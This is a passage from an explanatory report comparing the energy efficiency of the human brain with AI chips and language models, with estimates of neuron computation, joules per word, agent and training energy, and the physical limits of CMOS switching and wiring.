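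The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but modelling when neurons fire can take as much computing as modelling synapses. This is because a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, whereas a typical model checks at least a thousand times a second whether each neuron should fire. The table shows Carlsmith's estimates for 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
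|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion channels | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer neural network for each neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | about 2 × 10^21 |

These rates might fall if a model didn't have to check every neuron at every step. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and computing all its spikes for that period at once.

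### Reasons for a higher figure

Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. Simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites have channels that can start local spikes, so inputs can interact before they reach the cell body. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

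Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computing they can add. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and then applies a 10-FLOP non-linear function to decide whether to fire, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply such a function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to only 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total can grow at most about 11-fold.

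This argument assumes that the model processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's synapse budget avoids that assumption by counting only spikes that arrive. But if dendrites still need updating every millisecond, a hundred branches per neuron could raise the total about 100-fold.

The seven-layer network in the table comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do so accurately. When they removed the NMDA type of synaptic receptor from the neuron model, one hidden layer was enough.

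The 10^21 figure is still weak evidence about what the brain needs. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could do the same job, and they were predicting a simulated neuron to the millisecond, which may be more precise than any task requires. Carlsmith also points out that a system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily a powerful computer. A hurricane can't do a supercomputer's other work, even though it may take a supercomputer to forecast one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, teaching a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this.

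Tracking ion channels in every neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more than necessary. Such models reproduce the rhythms of the roughly 30-neuron circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach. Very different channel and synapse settings produce almost the same rhythm, so their exact values don't seem to matter much. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between fast and slow rhythms.

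Learning could also raise the figure. Carlsmith includes it because a computer that matched the brain would have to learn new tasks as well as a person does. The chemistry that changes a synapse's strength is complex, but many of the changes are slow, so a model might not need to update them often. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty but expects it to take less computing than ordinary signalling.

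Some simulations also update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike arrives. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a thousand steps per second, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take more than one FLOP. Shorter steps would raise the total. They might be needed to simulate an owl's auditory system, where neurons register the timing of a sound to within 10 microseconds, but perhaps few other circuits need such precision.

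### Reasons for a lower figure

Many older estimates assume that neurons fire far more often than the brain's energy supply allows. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. With 0.7 signals per second instead of 100, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10^15.

Synapses are also unreliable. Lennie assumes that half of the spikes reaching a synapse fail to release glutamate, so counting only those that succeed would halve the number of events. Modelling unreliable synapses may not require precise arithmetic. Carlsmith collected estimates that a synapse's strength holds between 0.25 and about 5 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

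The brain might use this randomness, in which case a model would have to reproduce it. That probably wouldn't take much extra computing, because drawing random numbers from a simple distribution is easy. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is still an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

A model of the brain may not need to simulate individual spikes, because the brain is noisy. In one large simulation, altering a single spike completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains work reliably despite constant small disturbances, so the exact timing of most spikes probably doesn't matter. If groups of neurons carry much the same signal, a model could track the average activity of each group.

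Counting physical parts can greatly overstate useful computation. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors and runs at 1.9 billion clock cycles per second. One operation per transistor per cycle would give 4 × 10^20 operations per second, about 40,000 times the chip's actual FP4 rate. A detailed model of the brain could lead to a similar overestimate if it simulates parts that only keep the brain working. Evolution also couldn't redesign the brain from scratch, so some of the brain's methods may be needlessly complicated.

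Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than the reasons for a higher one, but acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees favoured levels of detail that would take more computation, 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, but they weren't a random sample either.

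### From the brain's rate to the gap

The table compares a 20 W brain, at four possible operation rates, with the H100 and with Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip in late 2026. Rubin's efficiency is again NVIDIA's dense rates divided by a power rating of 2,300 W, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* also gives. A ratio above 1 means the brain does more operations per joule than the chip.

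| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP/J | Ratio to H100, FP16 | Ratio to Rubin, FP16 | Ratio to Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 | 29 | 3.3 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 | 2,900 | 330 |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 35,000 | 29,000 | 3,300 |

If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, both chips are more efficient than the brain, and Rubin in FP4 is about 30 times as efficient. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the brain is more efficient by a factor of tens of thousands in FP16 and thousands in FP4. Rubin in FP4 matches the brain if the brain's rate is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Even if each synaptic event counts as only one FLOP, Olin-Ammentorp's synapse count gives a range of 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which includes that rate, so synaptic events alone can't show whether the brain or Rubin is more efficient.

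The ratios use the chips' peak ratings. The earlier estimate for a B200 serving conversations was 2.5 × 10^11 useful FLOP/J, measured at the wall. Even a brain at 10^13 FLOP/s is twice as efficient as that.

### How NIST arrives at a million

The table's last row uses the rate from NIST's blog post, 10^18 FLOP/s, but the largest ratio in that row is 35,000, compared with the post's factor of a million. The figures differ mostly because the post compares the brain with Frontier, a supercomputer rated in FP64.

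Using a newer supercomputer rated in FP64 would hardly narrow the gap. The brain would still perform 680,000 times as many operations per joule as KAIROS, the Green500 leader in June 2026. Switching from FP64 to FP16 on an H100 reduces the brain's advantage from about 520,000 times to 35,000.

Madhavan's description of the brain in the post supports using lower precision. He calls it a sea of low-precision neurons and argues that high-precision hardware is a very inefficient way to run low-precision networks. The rest of the gap depends on the exaflop estimate, the highest he cites.

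Precision has a similar effect in Sharma's table, which assumes 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. On that assumption, the brain is about 850 to 85,000 times as efficient as El Capitan, a supercomputer rated in FP64. At the low end of that range, it is only 1.25 times as efficient as NVIDIA's B200 in FP4. But Sharma's figure for the B200, 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J, seems too high, because it is nearly five times the dense rating of the GB200 version and sparsity explains only a factor of two.

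### Is the FLOP the wrong unit?

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, argue that FLOP per joule cannot measure the efficiency of living neural tissue. They grew human neurons from stem cells on electrode arrays and used them to steer a simulated agent towards food. They say neurons process information through analogue, random and chemical processes rather than discrete arithmetic. They also say there is no agreed operation to count, because nobody yet knows exactly how neurons compute.

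The first objection is a good reason not to take the brain's "exaflop" literally, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's estimates, because he never assumes that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, we can compare the 700 W an H100 uses with the brain's 20 W.

Analogue signals don't rule out a digital model either. Noise limits how precisely a neuron's voltage can carry information. One estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the limit at about 100 distinguishable levels, or 6 to 7 bits, which a digital model can easily represent.

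The brain's chemistry may do some computations with almost no extra energy. The philosopher Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that interactions between proteins just happen in a cell, while simulating them on a computer can take a lot of arithmetic. If those interactions matter to thought, a digital computer might need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s to match the brain. If they don't, including them in a model would greatly exaggerate the brain's computing power.

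The second objection is harder to answer, and better recordings alone may not resolve it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that they could observe in complete detail. The methods found patterns in its activity but failed to explain how it processed information.

Zhou and colleagues therefore reported the power of their equipment without converting it to FLOP per joule. Across 67 of the units that house the neurons, the median was 22.7 W, compared with 579 to 641 W for a typical workstation with a GPU. Almost all the measured power went to the supporting hardware, so these figures are little evidence of how efficient the neurons are. Each culture started with at most 200,000 neurons, whose proportional share of a human brain's 20 W would be about 50 millionths of a watt.

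The workstation isn't a fair comparison either, because the artificial network that Zhou and colleagues tested against the neurons had just eight hidden units and needs very little computing. The neurons scored 18 to 25 per cent higher after the same number of interactions with the simulated world, but that is a measure of how quickly they learned rather than how much energy they used.

Counting synaptic events avoids assuming that the brain does floating-point arithmetic, but comparing the brain with a chip still requires deciding how many FLOP to count for each event. Measuring the energy each uses to complete the same task avoids this conversion, as long as the results are equally good.

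## Energy per word and energy to learn: people and language models

People and language models can now do some of the same work, such as answering questions and writing code, so their energy use can be compared directly.

### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp chose the word as the unit of work. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, and the brain runs on 20 W:

20 J/s × 60 s/min ÷ 200 words/min = 6 J per word

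Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, so the brain uses 4 to 12 J per word. Olin-Ammentorp took measurements of energy per token for 12 language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than people, and the difference was statistically significant. Qwen 3 32B, for example, used 0.151 J per token in conversation, or 0.30 J per word. Multiplying by 1.7 to include the rest of the data centre's energy use gives about 0.5 J, a twelfth of the brain's figure.

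During that minute of talking, the brain also sees, hears and keeps the body upright. Counting only the extra watt or so that a demanding task takes gives 0.3 J per word, the same as Qwen's figure at the chip. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full 20 W because a brain can't switch the other processes off. But a brain can't do without a body either, and counting the whole body's 100 W gives 30 J per word. The human figure can therefore vary 100-fold depending on what is counted.

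Conversation is also the fastest way people produce words. Someone who writes 500 finished words an hour uses 144 J of brain energy per word. Reasoning models also slow down on hard problems, because they write long passages that the user never reads. Chung and colleagues measured 95 J for an average conversational reply from Qwen 3 32B and 2,192 J for an answer to a graduate-level science question. If the user sees 300 words of that answer, it takes about 7 J per visible word, slightly more than speech and far less than careful writing. A brain would use 2,192 J in 110 seconds, and few people could answer such a question that quickly.

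These were open models, and not the strongest available. For commercial chatbots, outsiders mostly have to rely on the makers' averages. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), cites 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for Google's median Gemini text prompt and 0.34 Wh for OpenAI's average ChatGPT query. A watt-hour is 3,600 J, so 0.34 Wh is about 1,200 J, roughly what a brain uses in one minute. A person could speak 200 words in that minute, so by this figure ChatGPT uses less energy per word than the speaker's brain when its answer is longer than 200 words.

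Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in February 2026 that AI had probably caught up with people in energy per answer, leaving training aside (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). OpenAI has not published the breakdown behind its 0.34 Wh figure, which predates GPT-5. But the figure falls within the range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh that *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published figures, gives for a short chat answer.

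The machine's energy advantage is clearer for reading. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 75,000 words of input. A person reading 200 words a minute would need more than six hours for the same text, and their brain alone would use 125 Wh.

### Tasks that take hours

An AI agent works through a long task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. In an informal blog post, Anand compared agents with people on tasks like those in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Such a task takes a person about 6.7 hours, during which the brain uses 135 Wh. Anand estimated that an agent would use 50 to 500 Wh, so either could be about three times as efficient as the other. The estimate assumes 75,000 to 600,000 tokens, or 2.4 to 3 J per token. This is about five times the figure for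 Qwen 3 32B when reasoning, with data-centre overheads included, and is plausible for a larger model.

Estimates from people's own records of coding agents are mostly higher. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the electricity used in whole sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because most published figures describe a single query. Please Engage's *I'm Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage* (2026) quotes the result as 1,300 Wh on a median day. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports about 600 Wh for one user's median session and 3,000 Wh for an average day. *TokWatt* gives 2,150 Wh for a developer's day, but this probably isn't independent evidence, because it rests on two estimates and is exactly halfway between the daily figures of 1,300 and 3,000 Wh.

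None of these users could measure the electricity used at Anthropic's data centres, so they estimated energy from token counts. Their estimates depend heavily on how they treated text the agent rereads. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. The service stores its intermediate results for the old text to avoid processing it again, but the chip must still read those results to produce each new token.

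*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which used nearly a billion tokens. About 95 per cent of these were stored text that the model re-read, some 260 tokens for every one it wrote. A standard estimator that counts only the written tokens gave 190 Wh per working day. The paper's own estimator, which also includes re-reading, gave 4,900 Wh. Nobody has checked either estimator against metered energy use for conversations this long.

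Measurements on a smaller system suggest that re-reading may use less energy than Vartziotis and colleagues assume. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured the energy use of a coding agent on an NVIDIA A100 and found 967 millijoules per written token, 30.5 per new input token and 1.36 per re-read token. At those rates, re-reading would make up about 20 per cent of the total for the engineer's ten weeks, compared with 85 per cent in the higher estimate. The share would probably be larger in a busy commercial service, because users in a batch share the model's weights but not their stored conversations.

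The table converts several energy estimates into how long a person could work using the same amount of energy. The IEA's figure is for an agent that makes four to six calls to a reasoning model, and it counts only the energy used by the chips.

| Work done by an agent | Energy (Wh) | Hours of a brain at 20 W | Hours of a body at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task with reasoning (IEA) | 50 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
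| One delegated task (*TokWatt*) | 150 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Median coding session (Skeptical Science) | 600 | 30 | 6 |
| Day of coding, written tokens only (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 190 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Day of coding (Couch) | 1,300 | 65 | 13 |
| Day of coding (Skeptical Science) | 3,000 | 150 | 30 |
| Day of coding, with re-reading (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 4,900 | 245 | 49 |

An agent uses less energy than a person only if the work would have taken the person longer than the time shown. By Couch's estimate, a day's use of coding agents has to replace more than 65 hours of human work to use less energy than the brain, or more than 13 hours to use less than the whole body. Agents may replace 13 hours of work on a good day, but 65 hours is more than a week's work for a person.

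The agent's failed attempts also use energy. If it succeeds half the time at 150 Wh a try, each success takes 300 Wh on average, plus the energy used by the person who checks the results. For this reason, Vartziotis and colleagues argue that energy per completed task is the right measure. The human figures need the same correction, since people also make mistakes and start again.

### One user at a time

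Unlike a brain, which serves one person, a commercial model serves hundreds of requests at once. If it handled only one request at a time on a B200, Qwen 3 32B would use about 10 J per token, by the extrapolation in the section on digital chips. That is 20 J per word, more than three times the brain's 6 J. By the same formula, the chip would have to process about four requests at once to match the brain, or six or seven if the energy used by the rest of the data centre is included.

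An agent with a machine to itself is in a similar position. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a 27-billion-parameter model fixing software bugs on NVIDIA Blackwell hardware, one task at a time. The system's main memory drew 14 W, or 1 per cent of the total, so the whole system drew about 1,400 W. That is about 70 times the power of a human brain, so the agent would have to finish a task more than 70 times as fast as a person to use less energy than the person's brain. The graphics processors were nearly idle whenever the agent waited for a program to run. Measuring only those processors would have missed about 44 per cent of the energy.

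### The memory gap

The brain needs no batching, because its weights stay in its synapses, and it has room for far more of them than a chip has. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 4.7 bits each:

10^14 × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 59 × 10^12 bytes, or 59 terabytes (TB)

The higher synapse count gives 590 TB. The largest memory among the 170 accelerators in his survey was 288 GB, 200 to 2,000 times smaller. The comparison leaves out whatever a synapse stores besides its strength, and it doesn't show that a machine needs this much memory to do a person's work. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1 TB, and models of about that size can already write, translate and program.

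Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* works out what it would take to run a network as large as the brain on graphics processors. Suppose its weights occupy 10^15 bits, and the machine must bring all of them from memory chips about 3 cm away each time it updates the network. Cannell puts the energy of moving a bit along a wire at 10^-19 J per nanometre, and 3 cm is 3 × 10^7 nanometres:

10^15 bits × 10^-19 J/nm × 3 × 10^7 nm = 3,000 J

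A hundred updates a second would therefore take 300,000 W, or 15,000 times the brain's power, before counting any energy for arithmetic. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, and it has roughly one neuron for every 10,000 connections.

Current chips would do worse. The weights would fill the memory of about 1,560 H100s. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so the machine could make only 42 updates a second. At full power, the chips would draw 1.1 million watts.

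The 300 kW figure assumes that every weight moves at every update. If the machine fetched a weight only when a spike arrived, at the brain's average of 0.7 spikes a second, moving the weights would take about 2 kW. That is still 100 times the brain's power. Memory chips are also poor at fetching scattered numbers one by one.

Batching could also reduce the power per copy of the network. Cannell estimates that the roughly 1,000 processors needed to hold the network could do the arithmetic for 1,000 copies of it. If the copies shared each fetch of the weights, the power would fall from 300 kW to 300 W per copy, or 15 times that of a brain. But copies can share a fetch only while their weights are identical, so the saving would disappear if each copy learned from its own experience, as people do.

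### The energy of an upbringing

Olin-Ammentorp compares training a model with raising a person. The whole body takes part in gathering experience, so he uses its full 100 W:

100 W × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22 million Wh, or 22 megawatt-hours (MWh)

He finds that this is about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, but the match depends on how much text the model is trained on. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed could process roughly 400 billion tokens on 22 MWh, including the energy used by the rest of the data centre. Developers now often train models of this size on trillions of tokens, which would take several times as much energy or more.

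Frontier models need far more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 246 million hours of H100 time. It multiplies this by the chip's 700 W, by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that the equipment draws three-quarters of its maximum on average:

246 × 10^6 h × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 3.1 × 10^11 Wh

This is 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about as much energy as 14,000 upbringings. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements by xAI. Later models have probably needed more energy, since the power demand of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, according to Epoch AI.

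The final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The rest went to experiments and models that were never released. If xAI is similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh.

| What is counted | Energy | Upbringings |
|---|---|---|
| A brain for 25 years | 4.4 MWh | 0.2 |
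| A whole body for 25 years | 22 MWh | 1 |
| Training a 10-billion-parameter model (Olin-Ammentorp) | about 22 MWh | 1 |
| Grok 4, final training run | 310 GWh | 14,000 |
| Grok 4 with experiments, if the final run was a quarter | 1,240 GWh | 56,000 |

Language models need far more material to learn from than people do, which accounts for much of the difference. Someone who heard 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in fewer than 2 billion words in 25 years, about a thousandth of what a large model is trained on. People also use little energy to keep learning. A person's body uses 72 kilowatt-hours a month, and the brain changes only the synapses involved in a new experience, whereas standard training adjusts every weight in the model.

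### Evolution, bodies and shared training

Altman objected to comparing a model's training with a single answer from a person. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of food and the prior evolution, including the 100 billion people who have ever lived. At 22 MWh per person, their total would be about seven million times the energy of Grok 4's final training run.

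Counting the energy used in human evolution makes sense for abilities that people inherit, such as seeing in three dimensions or picking up a language quickly. But language models learn from text that people wrote, on machines that people designed, so that energy should be counted for the models too. People also have to learn much of what makes them useful at work, such as mathematics or a second language, within one lifetime. A training run is therefore more comparable to a person's upbringing, and the whole history of research behind it to evolution.

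Whether to count the body depends on the purpose of the comparison. The brain's 20 W is the right figure for judging how efficiently neural tissue computes. The body's 100 W is better for estimating the energy needed to keep a worker alive, though it leaves out the fuel used to grow and transport food. Neither figure measures the energy saved by giving a task to a machine, because the person still eats and the machine's consumption is added to theirs.

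The largest correction comes from sharing. One training run can serve everyone who uses the model, while an upbringing produces one person. OpenAI doesn't publish its training energy, but a rough estimate can combine Grok 4's 310 GWh with ChatGPT's traffic, which the IEA puts at 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025:

3.1 × 10^11 Wh ÷ (2.5 × 10^9 × 365) ≈ 0.34 Wh per prompt

Spread over a year of use, the energy used for training would roughly double the energy per answer, to 0.68 Wh. This is close to Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh per message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used for development.

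A person's 22 MWh, spread over perhaps 80,000 hours of working life, comes to 4.6 Wh a minute. Including the brain's own consumption, a one-minute answer takes 4.9 Wh, about seven times as much as the chatbot's. This method counts the whole of childhood toward paid work, which is harsh on the person. The chatbot's advantage also depends on how many answers it gives. A model trained on 310 GWh would need to give about 68 billion answers before its energy per answer fell to the human figure. At ChatGPT's rate that takes 27 days, or about three and a half months if the experiments are included, but a model with a thousandth of the traffic would need more than 70 years.

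## Physical limits on conventional digital chips

Chips have narrowed the gap with the brain mainly because newer generations do more operations per joule. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy per operation, but random noise, wires and leaking transistors will probably stop conventional chips from improving long before they reach it.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must release heat when it loses information. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a circuit resets it to 0 without checking which. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At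 temperature T, that requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J

Logic gates lose information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) reworks Landauer's example of such a gate. If all four input pairs are equally likely, two bits go in and on average 0.81 bits come out. The gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat. This minimum applies only to information that a circuit loses, so the reversible hardware discussed in a later section could avoid it.

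Converting the limit to operations per joule requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses eight bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. That gives about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about four million times the FP8 rating of NVIDIA's Rubin chip.

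### Why a reliable switch needs more

A transistor circuit represents a bit by holding charge on one side of an energy barrier. Heat jostles the electrons constantly, and now and then it carries the bit over the barrier into the wrong state. For a barrier of height E, the probability of an error is about

exp(−E/kT)

when E is much larger than kT. A barrier of only kT ln 2 would be useless, because the bit would be wrong at least a third of the time.

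The table shows how high the barrier must be on a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. The heights are based on the assumption that each transistor has one chance of error per cycle, which gives about 1.5 × 10^20 chances a second across the chip.

| Barrier | Energy (J) | Error probability | Errors on the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kT | 4.1 × 10^-20 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 7 × 10^15 per second |
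| 40 kT | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 4.2 × 10^-18 | about 600 per second |
| 50 kT | 2.1 × 10^-19 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | one every 35 seconds |
| 60 kT | 2.5 × 10^-19 | 8.8 × 10^-27 | one every 9 days |
| 70 kT | 2.9 × 10^-19 | 4.0 × 10^-31 | one every 540 years |

Each additional 10 kT of barrier height cuts the error rate by a factor of 22,000, so once the barrier is high enough, making a chip much more reliable takes little extra energy. A machine with 200,000 such chips would still have about one error a day at 70 kT. A neural network can tolerate occasional errors in its arithmetic, but a single error in the circuits that handle instructions or memory addresses can crash a program.

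Present gates use far more than 70 kT. Ho and colleagues put the energy of switching one at between 10^-16 and 10^-13 J, or 24,000 to 24 million kT. The energy is this high because a transistor and its wiring have to be charged to the full supply voltage before the next transistor responds, not because of noise. Moving a single electron through 0.7 V, a typical supply voltage, takes 27 kT, so two or three electrons would carry enough energy for a reliable bit, but even a gate at the low end of that range moves about 900.

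### The energy of switching

In their 2023 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a chip could become if engineers kept improving CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present digital chips. They considered 4-bit operations, since the shortest practical numbers should give the highest limit, and added two energies:

E = E(transistors) + E(wires)

The first is the energy of one switch, Q, times the number of switches per operation, N. They took Q to be 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J, a range that covers several earlier estimates. (They give the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4 × 10^-21 J, which is actually kT, but the error hardly matters in a range this wide.) The bottom of the range is about 7 kT. A switch with a barrier that low would fail about once in 1,400 tries, which looks too optimistic unless error correction takes almost no energy. The middle of the range on a logarithmic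 scale is 42 kT, which is more plausible but still a little low judging by the table above.

For N, Ho and colleagues started from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need

16 × 6 + 8 × 28 + 4 × 12 = 368 transistors

They rounded this down to 300 to allow for a tighter design. In a typical circuit only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any cycle, so an operation takes 30 switches at best. Their upper estimate was 3,000 switches, which assumes that the chip has ten times as many transistors per operation, to control the arithmetic, and that most of them switch.

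They based the tenfold overhead on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it does per cycle. If a third of those transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, there are about 49,000 per operation, ten times the 4,800 they estimate for a bare 16-bit multiplier. With these ranges, the transistors alone would limit a chip to between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J.

### The energy of wires

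Every switch also has to charge the wire that carries its signal to the next transistor. The energy for one operation is

C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of wire per switch, N the number of wires charged and V the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed at least one wire per switch and gave N the same range as before.

The capacitance of a chip's wires has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007. A wire and its neighbours act like the plates of a capacitor. Shrinking them reduces the area of the plates but also brings them closer together, and the two effects roughly cancel. This is why the energy needed to send a signal a given distance has fallen so little while transistors have improved.

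A few changes could lower the capacitance, but all have drawbacks. Thinner wires have a higher resistance, which delays signals. A better insulator could lower the capacitance by a factor of four at most, because ordinary silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. The best insulators also tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart makes signals travel further, and even light covers only 16 cm in one cycle of the H100's clock. Ho and colleagues nonetheless allowed for a tenfold improvement as an optimistic bound.

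To estimate wire length, they worked backwards from the H100's power. If wires used all 700 W and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each switch would charge about 240 nm of wire. This is five times the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's gate to the next), which is about 48 nm in a leading manufacturing process. They assumed that the factor of five would hold as transistors shrink. In the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, the gate pitch falls only to 38 nm by 2037, which gives 190 nm of wire. For the optimistic bound, they used a pitch of 2.5 nm, about five times the spacing of silicon's crystal lattice, which gives 12.5 nm of wire.

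Industry plans are much closer to the pessimistic end. The 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian chip research centre, keeps the gate pitch at 42 nm for several generations, according to Tom's Hardware. Chipmakers would instead fit in more transistors by stacking them.

The wire estimate also leaves out external memory. At today's 5 pJ per bit, fetching one 4-bit weight takes 20 pJ. A chip at the limit Ho and colleagues eventually reach could do about 94,000 operations with that energy. Unless memory improves too, such a chip would have to use each weight tens of thousands of times per fetch, compared with about 295 times on the H100. The model therefore gives a limit for peak efficiency, and delivered efficiency could level off much sooner.

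### Why leakage drops out

An older, flat transistor leaked about 10 billionths of an amp when switched off. At 0.65 V, leakage from 80 billion of them would use 520 W, three-quarters of the H100's rated power. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to overtake switching as the main use of energy in chips.

That didn't happen, partly because manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of a thin silicon fin and so shuts off the current more completely. Ho and colleagues cite a FinFET design that leaks about 2 × 10^-13 amps, which would reduce the chip's total leakage to 0.01 W. At their estimated limit, a chip doing 10^15 4-bit operations a second would use about 0.2 W for switching and wires. Leakage would add only 5 per cent to that, and they left it out of the model.

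Leakage may matter more than this suggests. The cited design is meant for ultra-low-power devices, and transistors built for speed generally leak more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the supply voltage stays high enough, yet their model allows voltages as low as 0.1 V.

### Combining the estimates

Each parameter has a range of possible values, so Ho and colleagues drew random values for all of them, treating each factor of ten within a range as equally likely, and calculated the efficiency for each set. They also let the parameters vary together or in opposition by random amounts, because they didn't know whether, for example, short wires and low voltages tend to go together. The geometric mean of the results, which is the average on a logarithmic scale, was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so roughly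 two-thirds of the results should lie between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

The published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, contains an error. It matches a formula that uses the voltage V instead of V². Using V² gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The error probably doesn't affect the main result much. A rough calculation that treats the parameters as independent gives a geometric mean for the whole model of about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/J with V² and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/J with V, and the published figure lies between the two.

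| Parameter | Range | Effect on its share of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and wires per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 100-fold |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 36-fold |
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 33-fold |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 15-fold |
| Capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 10-fold |

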